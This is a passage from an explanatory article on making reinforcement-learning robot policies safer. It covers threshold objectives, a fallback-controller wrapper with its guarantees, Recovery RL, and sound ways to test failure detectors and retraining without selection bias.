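|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 960 in 99% of episodes, −40 in 1% | 950 | 99% | 99% |
| Long | Always 940 | 940 | 100% | 0% |

Maximising the mean reward favours the short route despite its collisions, while maximising the chance of a reward of at least 900 favours the long route. Raising the threshold to 950 favours the short route again, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

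A high threshold can encourage dangerous behaviour. Suppose the target is 900 and the robot has earned 850 when someone blocks its path. If it waits, it will finish with 890. If it squeezes past, it has a 10% chance of finishing with 910 and a 90% chance of a collision, which would leave it with −150. Waiting has a much higher mean, 890 instead of −44, but it can't reach the target. The new objective gives 890 and −150 the same score, so it favours squeezing past.

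A low threshold has the opposite problem. With a threshold of 0, a robot could cover an eighth of its route, earn 125 points and park until time runs out. The time penalty of 120 points would leave it with 5, which counts as success. For most purposes, maximising the mean subject to a limit on the failure rate would be better.

Farhi tested the method on finding routes through a grid with random travel times, with the aim of arriving before a deadline. At one junction, the learned policy took a shorter but riskier route if fewer than about 17 time units remained, and a longer but more reliable one otherwise. In another example, extending the deadline from 80 to 90 units raised the chance of arriving on time from 36% to 84%. The method suits tasks in which arriving one minute late is as bad as arriving an hour late.

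The objective doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes still provides, on average, only one failure to learn from per 1,000 training episodes, so the objective may need to be combined with a failure search.

### Adding a fallback controller

If an engineer already has a slower but reliable controller, the selected policy may be usable alongside it. The wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues switches between the two using the learned policy's critic, the network that estimates future reward. It keeps the highest critic value it has accepted so far as a benchmark, and at each step it works as follows:

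1. In the goal region, use the fallback controller.
2. Elsewhere, if the critic's estimate exceeds the benchmark by at least a fixed amount ν, use the learned policy and raise the benchmark to the new estimate.
3. If it doesn't, use the learned policy anyway with probability p × λᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far and λ is less than 1.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback controller.

If the fallback controller eventually reaches the goal with at least some probability from every starting state, the combination is guaranteed to do so too, because the learned policy can control the system for only a limited number of steps. For example, if the critic's estimate starts at −300 and can't exceed 0, then with ν = 1 the benchmark can rise at most 300 times. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, the random choices add at most 100 steps on average. After the last of these steps, the fallback controller stays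 in control and takes the system to the goal.

This works even if the critic's estimates are inaccurate, as long as they have an upper limit, which an engineer can impose.

However, the basic guarantee does not limit how long the system takes to reach the goal. If λ is very close to 1, the learned policy may control almost all of a short episode. That probably explains why only 6 of 100 robots reached the goal under one setting in the treasure task. A second theorem gives probabilities of reaching the goal by a given time, but it requires stronger assumptions about the fallback controller.

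The wrapper also doesn't prevent collisions or other rule violations. If a delivery robot crashes and the episode ends, the fallback controller can't finish the journey. The method could therefore help a robot like P6, which drove in circles, but not P2 or P3.

The main drawback is that someone has to build a fallback controller and prove that it works. The critic must also run at every step, and with some training algorithms the learned policy must too, even when the fallback controller is acting. Using the fallback more often can lower the return if it is the weaker controller, although the safer setting in the treasure task did not reduce the return.

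Malaniya and colleagues describe other methods that are better suited to preventing collisions. One of them, Recovery RL, estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation and switches to a recovery policy if the chance is too high. Recovery RL starts from recorded violations, which selected policies could provide. But if the recordings contain only one kind of collision, the estimate may be poor for other kinds.

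### Keeping it as a test subject

A policy that is unsafe to deploy can still be useful for testing failure searches, retraining methods and safeguards. However, selected policies aren't typical of all policies with faults, because they failed within a limited number of random episodes and their returns dropped sharply when they did. The selection mostly misses policies whose failures are rarer or hardly affect the return.

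Suppose a tester selects 20 policies and runs each for 1,000 episodes to evaluate an alarm that warns of failures. If the policies hit furniture in 0.5% of episodes and fall down stairs in 0.005%, the tester would expect about 100 collisions and one fall. An alarm that detects every collision but no falls would catch 99% of these failures. If engineers train a policy that no longer hits furniture but still falls down stairs, the same alarm would catch none of its failures.

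A failure search may likewise work well when failures form large blocks of start conditions but badly when they are isolated points. Its success on policies that fail in 1% of episodes is therefore weak evidence that it will work on policies that fail once in 100,000 episodes, whose failures may be distributed differently.

Selection can also make a useless treatment look effective. The 32 policies selected in the earlier example averaged about 1.6 failures in 1,000 episodes, although their true average was 1.0. If an engineer retrained them without changing their true failure rate, a fresh test would still show an apparent 37% drop in failures. To avoid this, the engineer should measure the failure rate on confirmation episodes before retraining, and leave some selected policies unchanged for comparison.

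A better test group would also include policies whose failures were found only by search or formal verification, and some with no known failures. The tester should keep some policies out of a method's development and use them only for the final test. Morrill and colleagues held back between 20% and 96% of the policies in their experiments with RPOSST. For methods that detect or prevent failures, it also makes sense to hold back whole kinds of failure, such as every fall down the stairs.
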